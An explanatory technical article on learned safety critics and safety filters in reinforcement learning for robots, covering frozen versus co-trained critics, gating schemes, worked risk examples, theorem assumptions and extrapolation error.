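# Frozen safety critics and policies that keep learning

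## What is a safety critic, and how does it gate a learning policy?

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure, either at once or some way down the line. Researchers use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, because with robots and other physical machines some of the errors are expensive. A simple rule, the gate, compares the critic's estimate with a fixed limit. It lets a proposed action through, blocks it, or puts another action in its place. (Engineers also call such a gate a safety filter or a shield.)

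In some designs, the critic is trained first and then frozen, while the policy it gates keeps learning. That policy can end up behaving quite differently from the one that generated the critic's training data, so the critic's estimates may no longer hold.

### The learning problem

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot learning to lift a carton of milk out of a fridge. The robot's controller is the agent, and the arm, the fridge and the carton make up its environment. A state describes the situation at one moment: the joint angles, the gripper's speed and the carton's position. An action is a command to the motors. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually a neural network that gives some actions a higher probability than others. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward,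 a number that scores the step, such as 1 when the carton reaches the table and 0 before that.

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines a value function as that expected sum for a given policy, starting from a given state. The agent also keeps a replay buffer of past states, actions and rewards that it can learn from again. A large buffer holds experience from many versions of the policy, including early ones that performed poorly.

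Failure here means tipping the carton over. Someone then has to wipe up the milk and set out a new carton, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime.

### What the critic estimates

A useful estimate of risk has to look further ahead than the next state, because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

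The safety critic looks ahead by means of a recursion, much as a value function does. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, whose method goes by the name SQRL, write it in this form:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. If the milk is already on the floor, the risk is 1 and the calculation stops. If not, the risk is the expected risk of the next state s′ and the next action a′, multiplied by a discount factor γ. With γ at 0.9, a failure that is sure to happen in ten steps counts as a risk of about 0.35. With γ at 1, and with every attempt ending at the first failure, Q is the probability of ever failing.

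Suppose a fast tug has a 30% chance of tipping the carton at once, and otherwise leads to a state where the next action has a risk of 0.1. With γ at 0.9, the tug's risk is 0.9 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.33. A slow pull with a 2% chance of tipping the carton and a follow-up risk of 0.05 has a risk of about 0.06. If the gate's risk threshold ε is 0.2, the gate blocks the tug and allows the pull.

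The true expectation is unknown, so a neural network learns to estimate it from recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the next state and a failure label. For each transition, the target for Q(s, a) is 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ times the estimated risk at the next state and action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target. A delayed copy of the network provides the risk estimates used in the targets, so the targets don't shift sharply with every update. Over many records, the estimated risk spreads back from the spilled milk to the bad grip, and then to the rushed approach.

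The procedure needs records of failures to carry backwards, so Thananjeyan and colleagues produced them on purpose. In their navigation tasks they steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle, and in a block-lifting task they added noise to the arm's commands when it was close to the target so that it would knock blocks over.

The recursion also leaves open which policy selects a′. In SQRL and Recovery RL, it is the task policy with the gate already in place, so their critics are policy-conditioned. Srinivasan and colleagues train the SQRL critic on a smaller buffer of recent runs by the gated policy instead of the full replay buffer. Their reason is that a nearly random policy early in training might take a cautious action and then a reckless one, and the critic would learn to rate the cautious action as unsafe.

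The alternative is a policy-independent critic, which assumes the robot will take the safest available action at every later step. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains one for a humanoid robot. It estimates the worst harm along the way, rather than a probability of failure, with the recursion Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min Q(s′, a′)}, where h(s) measures the harm in state s and the minimum runs over all next actions. Such a critic estimates whether the robot can still avoid spilling the milk, whereas a policy-conditioned critic estimates whether the robot, given its habits, will spill it.

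### Three kinds of gate

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. The critic and its threshold form the monitor. Gates differ mainly in how they handle an action that fails the check, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts them on this basis into masking, replacement and projection.

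SQRL uses masking and resampling. On paper, the gate sets the probability of every action with an estimated risk above ε to zero and rescales the rest. A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so in practice the gate works from a sample:

1. The task policy proposes a batch of actions for the current state.
2. The critic scores each of them, and the gate discards those above ε.
3. The gate picks one of the remaining actions at random, with weights that depend on how probable each was under the task policy.
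4. If none remains, the gate takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

SQRL runs in two phases. During pre-training, in a setting where failures are tolerable, the critic and the policy learn together, and the gate favours actions just under the threshold to collect data on where the boundary lies. During fine-tuning, the policy learns a harder task: a four-legged robot that practised at 0.3 metres per second now has to run at 0.4. The critic gates every action in this phase and also supplies a penalty in the policy's training objective, but it does not keep learning. The fine-tuning pseudocode updates the policy and two multipliers but not the critic. The prose is a little less clear on this point, because the related-work section mentions a safety layer that can adapt alongside the policy.

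Recovery RL replaces the action instead. It keeps two policies, a task policy that learns only from the reward and a recovery policy that learns only to reduce the critic's estimate of risk. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If the estimated risk is at most ε, the robot carries it out. If the risk is higher, the robot discards the proposal and carries out an action from the recovery policy, and control goes back to the task policy as soon as one of its proposals passes. The recovery policy can be a network trained directly against the critic, or a planner that simulates several steps with a learned model of the robot and uses the critic's estimate as the cost. In both versions the critic triggers the rescue and also steers it, so an error about one region of states can spoil both. (SQRL's last resort, the lowest-risk action in the batch, has the same weakness.)

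The remaining option is to replace the proposed action with the nearest one that passes. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) built an early version, called a safety layer, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. Their network predicts how a measured quantity, such as the distance to a wall, will change over a single step. It treats the change as proportional to the action, so the smallest sufficient correction takes only a few lines of arithmetic to compute. Suppose the carton leans at 10 degrees, the limit is 15, and each unit of pull adds 2 degrees. A proposed pull of 4 would bring the lean to 18 degrees, so the layer cuts the pull to 2.5, which brings the lean exactly to the limit.

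This predicts one step rather than the long-run risk, so strictly speaking it is not a safety critic. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a critic. The nearest safe action then has no simple formula, so they trained a second network to output the correction directly. Searching over 1,025 sampled actions took 18 times as long as using this network. In some states no action passes the critic's check, so there is no nearest safe action. Their training penalty pushes the correction network towards the least harmful action in those states, and the humanoid learned to fall away from a protected area when a hard push made staying upright too dangerous.

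The choice of gate affects which actions the robot carries out. Wang and colleagues warn that switching to a fallback can make a machine jerk back and forth when the task controller keeps driving it towards the boundary, whereas the nearest-action correction is smoother. Krasowski and colleagues note that projection moves every rejected action to the edge of the permitted set, so the robot visits that edge far more often than the interior. At that edge, a small error in a learned critic's estimate is enough to let through an action that should be blocked.

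### The gate as part of the environment

For the task policy, adding a gate has the same effect as changing the physics. A fast tug that would have tipped the carton now makes the arm back away, because the recovery policy has taken over. Thananjeyan and colleagues define new dynamics in which an action has its usual effect if it passes the gate and the recovery action's effect if it doesn't. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, do the same for the reward and treat the gate as part of the environment.

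When the gate replaces a tug with a retreat, Recovery RL stores the event twice. Both records show that the carton stayed upright, but the task policy's buffer lists the proposed tug as the action, while the critic's buffer lists the retreat that the arm carried out. Without the record of the tug, the task policy could not connect its proposal with the outcome and might keep proposing the tug indefinitely.

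What the task policy learns from that record, though, is that tugging gets it nowhere. It does not learn that tugging is dangerous, because under the gate it isn't. In the purest designs no safety term enters the task policy's objective at all, and only the gate stands between a reckless proposal and the motors. (Some designs subtract a penalty from the reward at every intervention. Krasowski and colleagues found that this improved training in their experiments.)

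Oh and colleagues prove that, with a perfect gate, the best policy in the gated environment, run through the same gate, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. By "perfect" they mean that the gate intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can still be kept safe. Their own learned gate, which used a neural network's estimate of safety at each step, did not meet this standard and allowed some violations.

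### False acceptance and false rejection

A learned gate can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when the gate passes a dangerous action because its risk estimate is below ε while the true risk is above it. A false rejection occurs when the gate blocks a safe action. Krasowski and colleagues survey gates that rely on a mathematical model of the system. These gates may reject safe actions but never pass an unsafe one, a guarantee that a neural network fitted to samples lacks.

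A false acceptance can do more harm than a false rejection. It can spill the milk or, with a heavier machine, injure someone. The gate can sometimes correct the error at the next step, but only if some action can still prevent the failure, and no action can stop the car two feet from the wall in time. A false rejection usually loses a little time or reward. If it happens everywhere, the robot never gets the carton out of the fridge, which is a real loss, but people can undo it.

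False acceptances are also easier to notice than false rejections. When a false acceptance ends in failure, the failure is visible and leaves a record. After a false rejection, the robot does something else, so no one finds out what the blocked action would have led to.

Lowering ε means that fewer unsafe actions are accepted but more safe ones are rejected. In a simulation by Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent took the long way around two lava pits when the threshold was 0.05 and went straight between them when it was 0.2. Changing ε doesn't correct the critic's risk estimates, so if the critic gives a deadly action a risk of 0.01, no practical threshold will reject it.

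### Why freeze the critic?

A frozen critic keeps the same parameters while the task policy trains, whereas a co-trained critic keeps learning from new data. SQRL freezes its critic during fine-tuning, but Recovery RL and FAITH update theirs throughout. Co-training appears to have an advantage because the critic can keep up with the policy, while the arguments for freezing are mostly practical.

Failures are the most informative new data for a critic, particularly those that follow a false acceptance, but the gate is meant to prevent them. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest collecting these failures early, in simulation, with the robot moving slowly, or with a person standing by. If a critic needs new failures to stay accurate, the real robot has to keep failing.

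Testing is another reason. Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers who have verified a safety mechanism need not verify it again whenever the main controller changes. Their opening example is a system on the F-16 that rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up when a crash is imminent. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The argument holds for that system because the system depends on the aircraft and the ground, not on who is flying. It applies less well to a policy-conditioned critic, whose estimates depend on how one policy behaves.

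A fixed gate also gives the task policy a stable environment to learn in. If the gate changes, a tug it once allowed may trigger a retreat, and earlier records no longer describe the policy's environment. Oh and colleagues assume a gate that does not change over time in their convergence result. They add that one gate can serve any number of task policies, provided that the physics and the definition of failure stay the same.

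Two experiments lend this modest support. Dalal and colleagues tried updating their safety model during training, saw no benefit, and reported results only for the fixed version. However, their model predicts physics one step ahead, which does not depend on the policy. Zhang and colleagues froze a fully trained filter and trained a new task policy with it in place. In a simple braking problem, the new policy stayed safe in 99.98% of runs, compared with 100% when the filter and policy were trained together. Because the task was the same, the filter's training had already covered most of the actions the new policy would propose.

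### How a frozen critic goes wrong

If the physics changes, a frozen critic can be wrong even about a policy that has not changed. In one variant of the four-legged robot task, Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction of the robot's feet between pre-training and fine-tuning. After a change like that, the same action in the same state has different consequences, and correcting the critic requires information about the new physics.

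The harder case is when the floor, fridge and carton stay the same and only the task policy keeps learning. Three things can then make the critic wrong.

The true risk may have changed. Gripping the carton by its top edge is fairly safe if the robot always lifts slowly afterwards. Once the robot has learned to swing the carton out in one movement, the same grip in the same state is riskier, and an estimate that used to be correct is now too low.

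The policy may also propose actions outside the critic's coverage, which is the set of states and actions in its training data. For example, the robot may discover that it can hook the carton with its wrist. If the training data contains nothing similar, the critic still returns a number, but that number is an extrapolation.

Training may also push the policy toward actions whose risk the critic underrates. Suppose the critic overrates the risk of some fast movements and underrates the risk of others. The gate blocks the first group and allows the second. The allowed movements earn reward, so the policy learns to propose more of them. A critic that is accurate on average can then be badly wrong about the actions the robot takes.

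## Does the true risk change when the policy changes?

For a policy-conditioned critic, the true risk changes when the policy changes, and no amount of training data prevents this. For example, the top-edge grip on the milk carton became riskier once the robot learned to swing the carton out, even though the grip was the same.

Researchers write this kind of risk as Q^π(s, a), where π is the policy that picks every action after a. Changing π changes this function, so the true risk of a given state and action can change even if that pair appears thousands of times in the training data. This problem is therefore separate from missing coverage.

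### Ten corners

Suppose a walking robot follows a route with ten corners. At each corner it can go around, which is slow but never causes a fall, or cut across, which is faster but has a 4% chance of causing a fall. A fall ends the attempt. The gate blocks any action with an estimated risk above 10%. For simplicity, there is no discounting, so an action's risk is the probability that the robot falls at that corner or a later one.

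The critic learns from a policy that cuts 10% of the time. Give it unlimited data and a network that fits the data exactly. A robot that cuts the first corner gets across with probability 0.96. At each of the nine corners after that, it has a 10% chance of cutting and so a 0.4% chance of falling. The risk of the first cut is

1 − 0.96 × 0.996⁹ ≈ 0.074

or 7.4%, and the gate lets it through. Cuts at later corners have less of the route ahead of them and score lower, down to 4% at the last corner, so the gate lets those through too. Nothing is wrong so far. This robot falls in 3.9% of attempts, well inside the limit.

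Then the engineers freeze the critic, and the policy keeps learning. A faster time earns more reward, so the policy cuts corners more often until it cuts every one. The critic's estimate for the first cut is still 7.4%, and the gate still allows every cut, but the robot now falls in 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%, of attempts.

| Corners the policy cuts | Frozen estimate for the first cut | True risk of the first cut | Attempts that end in a fall |
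|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 7.4% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 7.4% | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| 100% | 7.4% | 33.5% | 33.5% |

The true risk of the first cut passes 10% once the robot cuts about 18% of corners, so this can happen without an extreme policy.

The performance difference lemma explains the missing risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) applies this identity to safety. The new policy's total risk equals the old policy's total risk plus, for each step the new policy takes, how much riskier its action is than the old policy's usual behaviour at that point. Here each cut adds about 3.5 percentage points. The frozen critic's estimate includes this extra risk only for the immediate cut, and is based on the old policy's behaviour after that. But the new policy incurs the extra risk at every corner it reaches,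 which adds 29.6 points over the route. Together with the old policy's 3.9%, this makes 33.5%.

A frozen critic can also overestimate risk. If it had learned from a robot that always cuts corners, it would put the risk of *going round* the first corner at 30.7%, because nine cuts would follow. If the policy then became more careful, the critic would still reject this safe action.

For the robot that always wants to cut, a correct critic has to take the gate into account, because the gate decides which later cuts happen. The risks are easiest to work out from the end of the route. A cut at the tenth corner has a risk of 4%, so the gate allows it. A cut at the ninth would be followed by one more, for a total risk of 7.8%, which the gate also allows. A cut at the eighth would be followed by two more, for a total of 11.5%, so the gate blocks it and the robot goes round. A cut at the seventh would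 also be followed by those last two cuts, so its risk is 11.5% too and the gate blocks it. The same is true of every earlier corner. The robot therefore cuts only the last two corners, and its total risk is 7.8%.

So a policy-conditioned critic can enforce the limit, as long as it matches the policy now running through the gate. If a robot instead planned to cut only the first corner, its total risk would be 4%, and a critic conditioned on that robot's policy would allow the cut.

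### SQRL's theorem

SQRL, the method that trains a critic first and then gates a new task with it, comes with a theorem that appears to rule out the 33.5%. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the algorithm produces during fine-tuning, once gated, has a discounted probability of failure below the threshold ε. They need four assumptions, which they make for the analysis and not in their experiments:

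1. The critic gives the true probability of future failure for every state and action the robot experiences.
2. If an action can lead straight to a failure, it does so with a probability above ε.
3. The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that come up in fine-tuning.
4. In every state that is not yet a failure, some action has a chance of leading to another such state.

The corner-cutting robot example meets most of these assumptions. Its critic is exact for the policy that produced the data. That policy sometimes cut and sometimes went round at every corner, so coverage is complete. The robot can always go round. The example violates the second assumption because a cut leads to a fall with a probability of 4%, which is neither zero nor above 10%.

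The proof depends on that assumption. Srinivasan and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose the gated policy fails with a probability above ε. Then at some point it must take an action that can lead straight to a failure. By the second assumption, that action has a risk above ε. But the gate blocks every such action, so the policy can't have taken it. The argument requires a single action with a risk above ε, and the corner example has none. Ten cuts at 4% each carry a combined risk of 33.5%, although each cut is within the limit.

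The theorem therefore doesn't cover small risks that accumulate. The assumption rules out tolerating any risk. If every action that could cause a failure is above ε, and the gate blocks everything above ε, the gated robot never fails, so a 10% threshold allows no risk at all. In the corner example, setting ε to 3% satisfies the assumption because 4% is then above the threshold, but the gate also blocks every cut.

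(Two of the details are looser than they should be. The critic multiplies a failure at the next step by the discount γ, so the proof needs an immediate risk above ε/γ, not just above ε. The fourth assumption is also very weak as written. A state in which every action is a coin toss between survival and failure satisfies it, and the gate has nothing safe to choose there.)

The proof also switches between two critics. At the start, the critic estimates risk for the gated pre-trained policy. When Srinivasan and colleagues expand the current policy's probability of failure, the critic in the formula estimates risk for the current policy. They then return to the gate to derive the contradiction. In a corollary about all the policies in fine-tuning, each policy is gated by its own newly evaluated critic, although the fine-tuning pseudocode never updates the critic. The switch is harmless under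 the second assumption, because the chance that an action causes a failure at the very next step does not depend on which policy follows, and by assumption that chance is already enough to block the action. Without the assumption, the two critics' estimates can be as far apart as 7.4% and 33.5%.

A narrower result holds without the second assumption. If the critic matches the gated policy that is running, that policy's total risk is the average risk of the actions it might take first. All of those actions passed the gate, so the average is below the threshold. This is why the matched critic kept the robot at 7.8%. But this requires re-estimating the critic as the policy changes, which freezing rules out.

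Even a matched critic controls only the discounted risk. By default, SQRL uses a threshold of 0.1 and a safety discount of 0.7, so a failure that is certain to happen in ten steps counts as a risk of less than 3%. With these settings, a critic matched to a robot that cuts every corner still rates the risk of the first cut at 8.4%. This is below the threshold, so the gate allows the cut, and the robot falls in a third of its attempts even though the discounted bound holds.

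SQRL's code also differs from its definitions in how it trains the critic. By definition, the critic estimates risk for the task policy with the gate in place, but Srinivasan and colleagues compute the training targets by drawing the next action from the task policy *without* the gate. Early in training, the critic predicts that most actions will fail, so with the gate in the targets it would wrongly reject most of the safe ones. The change is understandable, but it ties the critic to the task policy's raw proposals, which fine-tuning is meant to change.

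### Conditioning on a policy that never learns

When a critic's risk estimate depends on a policy that is still changing, one remedy is to make it depend on a fixed policy instead. Wagener and colleagues do this in a method called SAILR. Their critic estimates the risk of an action assuming that a fixed fallback policy takes over afterwards. The task policy can then keep learning without making the estimate false.

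The gate compares the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy with the risk of following the fallback policy straight away. If the first risk exceeds the second by more than an allowance η, the fallback policy takes over. Wagener and colleagues prefer this comparison to a fixed limit on risk because, in states where even the fallback policy has a high risk, a fixed limit would block every action, including those no worse than the fallback. The comparison still lets the task policy take those actions.

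They prove a bound that holds for *any* task policy. With an exact critic, the discounted risk of the gated policy is at most the fallback policy's own risk from the start plus η/(1 − γ). The second term is the small allowances adding up. With γ at 0.99, an allowance of 0.1% per step can grow to 10%. (If the critic underrates risk by some amount at each step, that amount grows by the same factor.)

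If the fallback policy always goes round, its risk is zero, and a cut is 4 percentage points riskier at every corner. With η at zero, the gate blocks every cut, so the robot is as safe as its fallback policy no matter what it has learned. With η at 10%, the gate allows all ten cuts, and their risks still accumulate even though fixing the policy behind the critic has removed the drift.

### Assuming the best from now on

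The policy-independent critic estimates risk as if the safest available action will be taken at every later step. The mathematics comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that identifies the states from which a system can still be kept safe. *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) applied it to systems that learn by trial and error.

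The starting point is a margin h(s), which is negative if s is a failure and otherwise measures how far away failure is. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the safety value in this form, where f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max V(f(s, a)) }

The maximum runs over all actions. V is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as it can from here on. (FAITH's recursion is the same idea with the signs reversed, because it measures harm instead of margin.)

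Suppose a car's speed, measured in metres per step, can change by 1 at each step, and h is the car's gap to a wall in metres. If h is 3 and the speed is 2, the driver can brake to 1, roll forward a metre and stop with 2 metres to spare, so V is 2. If the speed is 4, full braking still carries the car forward by 3, then 2, then 1 metres. It needs 6 metres to stop, so V is −3, even though h is still 3.

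From a gap of 3 and a speed of 2, a driver who holds that speed for one step can still stop with the bumper just touching the wall, so holding has a value of 0. A driver who accelerates cannot stop in time. A gate that requires a value of at least 0 therefore allows braking and holding but blocks acceleration.

In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) compare this value with a policy-conditioned version, which replaces the best action with the one the policy would take. If the driver never brakes, the car at a gap of 3 and a speed of 2 is certain to crash. The states from which a particular policy stays safe are always a subset of those from which some policy could stay safe. Both notions are in current use. For example, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines its feasible set for a given policy.

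The larger of these sets, which contains every state with a value of at least 0, is the maximal safe set. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that finding some safe set is usually easy. For example, a robot that never moves will never hit anything, but it also can't do its task. The maximal set matters because it gives the task policy as much freedom as safety permits.

Computing it exactly is another matter. The cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes, and Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous ones. Their driving tasks have 40 or more. For anything that size, engineers train a network to approximate the value, and here discounting comes back in. Repeated updates of the plain recursion don't reliably converge, so Fisac and colleagues mix in some of the present margin.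 *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives a policy-conditioned form of their equation. With the best action and the signs used here, it becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · min{ h(s), max V(f(s, a)) }

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value, but a low γ can give the wrong sign. For the car that needs 6 metres and has 3, a γ of 0.9 gives about −2.0, which is still a rejection. A γ of 0.5 gives about +0.9, so the gate would treat the doomed car as safe.

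### The perfect-filter theorem

Freezing a safety critic does no damage if the critic represents the maximal safe set exactly. Oh and colleagues' perfect filter replaces a proposed action only if that action could take the system out of this set, and the replacement is always a safe action, meaning one that cannot. They prove, in the first part of their theorem, that the filtered system never leaves this set, whatever sequence of task policies a learning algorithm produces.

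The proof is by induction. The system starts inside the set, and at each step the filter outputs a safe action, which keeps the next state inside the set. No state in the set is a failure, so the system never fails. The argument doesn't depend on the task policy, so the conclusion holds even if the policy changes after every step or always proposes the worst action it can find.

The robot that always tries to cut shows how this differs from SQRL, where the guarantee for one action relied on a forecast of what the policy would do later. Here the forecast is about what the filter can do later, and the filter makes it true by intervening. For example, a perfect filter keeps a driver who never brakes safe by braking for them.

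The filter can guarantee safety with any failure-free set that it can always keep the system inside, even if the set isn't maximal. The set's size affects how often the filter interferes. A set larger than the maximal one loses the guarantee, because Oh and colleagues also show that every fixed policy has some chance of failing when it starts outside the maximal set.

The theorem also requires the physics and the definition of failure to be the same as when the engineers computed the filter. The physics includes the strength of the motors and brakes, since braking distance determines where the boundary lies. The definition of failure matters because a filter computed to prevent falls does not protect against spills. Every run must start inside the safe set, and the filter must receive the true state. If a sensor reports a 3-metre gap as 6 metres, the filter will make the wrong decision even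 if its value function is correct. The task, the reward and the learning algorithm can all change.

The physics here includes other people and machines. Hsu and colleagues list the behaviour of nearby agents among the operating conditions that a guarantee depends on. If a robot starts to move more aggressively and pedestrians respond by keeping their distance, the policy has changed the environment, and the filter's model of the pedestrians is out of date.

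Some designs monitor for such changes. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a filter that intervenes near the boundary of the safe set and also when new observations reduce confidence in the model behind the guarantee. A quadrotor learned to fly under this filter without crashing and backed away safely from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced in flight.

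All of this is about an exact filter, and a network's estimate of V can be wrong like any other estimate.

### Why the threshold has to be zero

A policy-independent critic does not by itself solve the problem of the ten corners. It assumes that the robot will go round every later corner, so it rates each cut at 4%. This is an accurate measure of how safe the robot could still be, because at every corner it really could go round all the rest. But the robot keeps cutting corners, and the gate, with a threshold of 10%, passes all ten cuts. The robot therefore falls in 33.5% of attempts, exactly as it did with the frozen policy-conditioned critic.

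At a lower threshold, the policy-independent critic does worse than the frozen policy-conditioned critic. With the limit at 5%, the policy-conditioned critic blocks all but the last three of the ten cuts, which lowers the total to 11.5%, while the policy-independent critic still passes all ten.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same thing. A system faces three hazards, each with a 10% chance of failure, and it can avoid the first two but not the third. The safest policy fails 10% of the time and the riskiest 27.1%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a kind of gate that blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set amount over the safest option. Taking either avoidable hazard raises the risk by 9 points, so a gate of this kind that tolerates 10 points will allow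 both.

These gates do not track the risk a run has already accumulated. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its shield ignores this risk to keep the computation manageable. A gate that tracks it can do better, and *RECREG* (2026) proves a limit on total risk when the per-step allowances sum to at most ε.

Keeping count has a drawback, however, which Heck and colleagues show with a small example. A coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain failure, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the bad door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. Suppose the robot is in the first room and reaches for the bad door. If the gate stops it, the gate may be interfering with a policy that takes the bad door only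 in that room, which is acceptable. If the gate lets it through, it must block the bad door in the second room, and it will then interfere with the acceptable policy that takes the bad door only there. The right decision depends on what the robot would have done in the second room, which it never entered.

Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no gate can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. This conflict disappears at a threshold of zero, because a policy that takes a bad door anywhere is unacceptable, so the gate can block that door regardless of what the policy does in the other room.

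The perfect-filter theorem relies on the same rule. Oh and colleagues require the probability of failure to be zero, and an action counts as safe only if *none* of its possible outcomes leaves the safe set. At the ten corners, this rule forbids every cut, so the robot always goes round and never falls, whatever the task policy has learned to propose. The guarantee needs both policy independence, which keeps the estimate valid while the policy changes, and the zero-failure rule, which stops small risks from adding up.

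The rule makes the robot give up every shortcut, including a single cut at 4% risk that its owners might have accepted. Hsu and colleagues consider a small permitted probability of failure reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but not for a self-driving car, where rare events can matter most.

The theorem also has nothing to apply to if no action is perfectly safe. If going round a corner carried a 0.01% chance of a fall, no action at any corner would satisfy the rule, and the maximal safe set would be empty. Engineers avoid this by assuming limits on disturbances, such as a maximum gust strength or a maximum floor slipperiness. A filter computed under those limits can guarantee zero failures, but only while the wind and the floor stay within them.

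## How reliable is the critic on actions it has not seen?

A policy-independent critic assumes the safest actions from now on, so the true risk doesn't shift as the task policy learns. But a network still has to learn that risk from a finite set of recorded states and actions, and a policy that keeps learning may eventually propose an action outside those records, such as hooking the milk carton with the wrist.

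### An estimate with nothing behind it

Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on the recorded pairs of states and actions. A pair missing from the records adds nothing to the error, so training never corrects the estimate for that pair. The network still returns an estimate, which depends on the network's design, its random starting weights and the nearest recorded pairs.

Suppose the records contain pulls on a carton of 1, 2 and 3 units, with risks of 2%, 4% and 6%. Two networks fit these records perfectly. One continues the line and predicts a 16% risk for a pull of 8 units, while the other levels off after the last record and predicts 6%. In reality, the carton catches on the lip of the shelf at anything above 5 units and nearly always tips. Both networks underestimate the risk, but if the critic blocks actions with a predicted risk above 10%, only the network that levels off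 allows the pull.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term "extrapolation error" for a critic's errors on unseen actions in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They write that without enough data near a state and action, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. They also describe two related problems. When an action's outcome is partly random, a few records may give the wrong probabilities. And because training samples the records uniformly, the network fits rare actions less closely than common ones. Giving rare records more weight can improve that fit, but *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that no weighting can reconstruct a state-action pair missing from the data.

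The training data has to cover combinations of states and actions. The robot may have spent hours with its wrist beside the carton without ever hooking it. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) compares a safety score based on the state alone with one that also uses the action. The score that uses the action is meaningful only for actions like those in the data. On a simulated hopping robot, it led to an average safety cost of 29.1 over three runs, against 18 over five runs for the state-only score. The runs vary a lot, so the comparison is only suggestive. A gate has to judge an action before the robot takes it, so to use a state-only score it would also need a model that predicts the next state.

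*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that errors can also occur in familiar states, which is one reason some gates track their own uncertainty.

### How one bad guess reaches familiar states

The critic's recursion carries these errors to states and actions with plenty of data. The target for each record includes the estimated risk of the next state and the next action. The next state comes from the records, but the next action often comes from the policy, and the data may contain nothing like it. (Researchers call this use of one estimate to train another bootstrapping.)

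Say the wrist hook has a true risk of 0.6 and the critic puts it at 0.1. If the policy always follows a certain approach with the hook, the target for that approach includes the 0.1. Fujimoto and colleagues write the resulting error e, the true value minus the estimate, as a recursion of its own. Where the records give the right odds for the next state, it reduces to

e(s, a) = γ · E[e(s′, a′)]

With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.5 on the hook becomes 0.45 on the approach, 0.405 one step earlier, and about 0.30 five steps before the hook. Thousands of records of the approach don't correct the error, because the network is closely fitting targets that are wrong.

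Freezing the critic stops the spread, since a frozen critic has no more targets to fit. It also makes permanent whatever has already spread.

Errors on unseen actions can cause false acceptances as well as false rejections. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation doesn't necessarily favour high values, but that repeatedly picking the best-looking action creates a bias. A policy-independent critic does this when it computes its targets, by picking the next action with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose ten unfamiliar actions all have a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's estimates are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. The estimates are right on average, but the critic uses the lowest one, 0.1, in its target and so understates the risk.

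A critic can avoid such guesses by using only the recorded next action. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) explain in *V-OCBF* that the critic then describes the policy that produced the records, including its poor decisions, which makes the estimated safe set too small. Their method gives more weight to the better outcomes among the recorded actions, so it moves towards the safest action in the data without scoring any action outside the data. In their tests, it led to substantially fewer violations than the methods they compared it with. In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues take the simpler precaution of training two safety critics and using the higher risk estimate.

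Ordinary reinforcement learning corrects many of these errors during training. If the critic overrates an action's reward, the policy tries the action and the lower reward enters the data. For this reason, *For SALE* (2023) describes extrapolation error as mainly a problem for learners with a fixed dataset. A gate interferes with this correction because the outcomes of rejected actions are never recorded, and a frozen critic doesn't learn even from the recorded outcomes of accepted actions.

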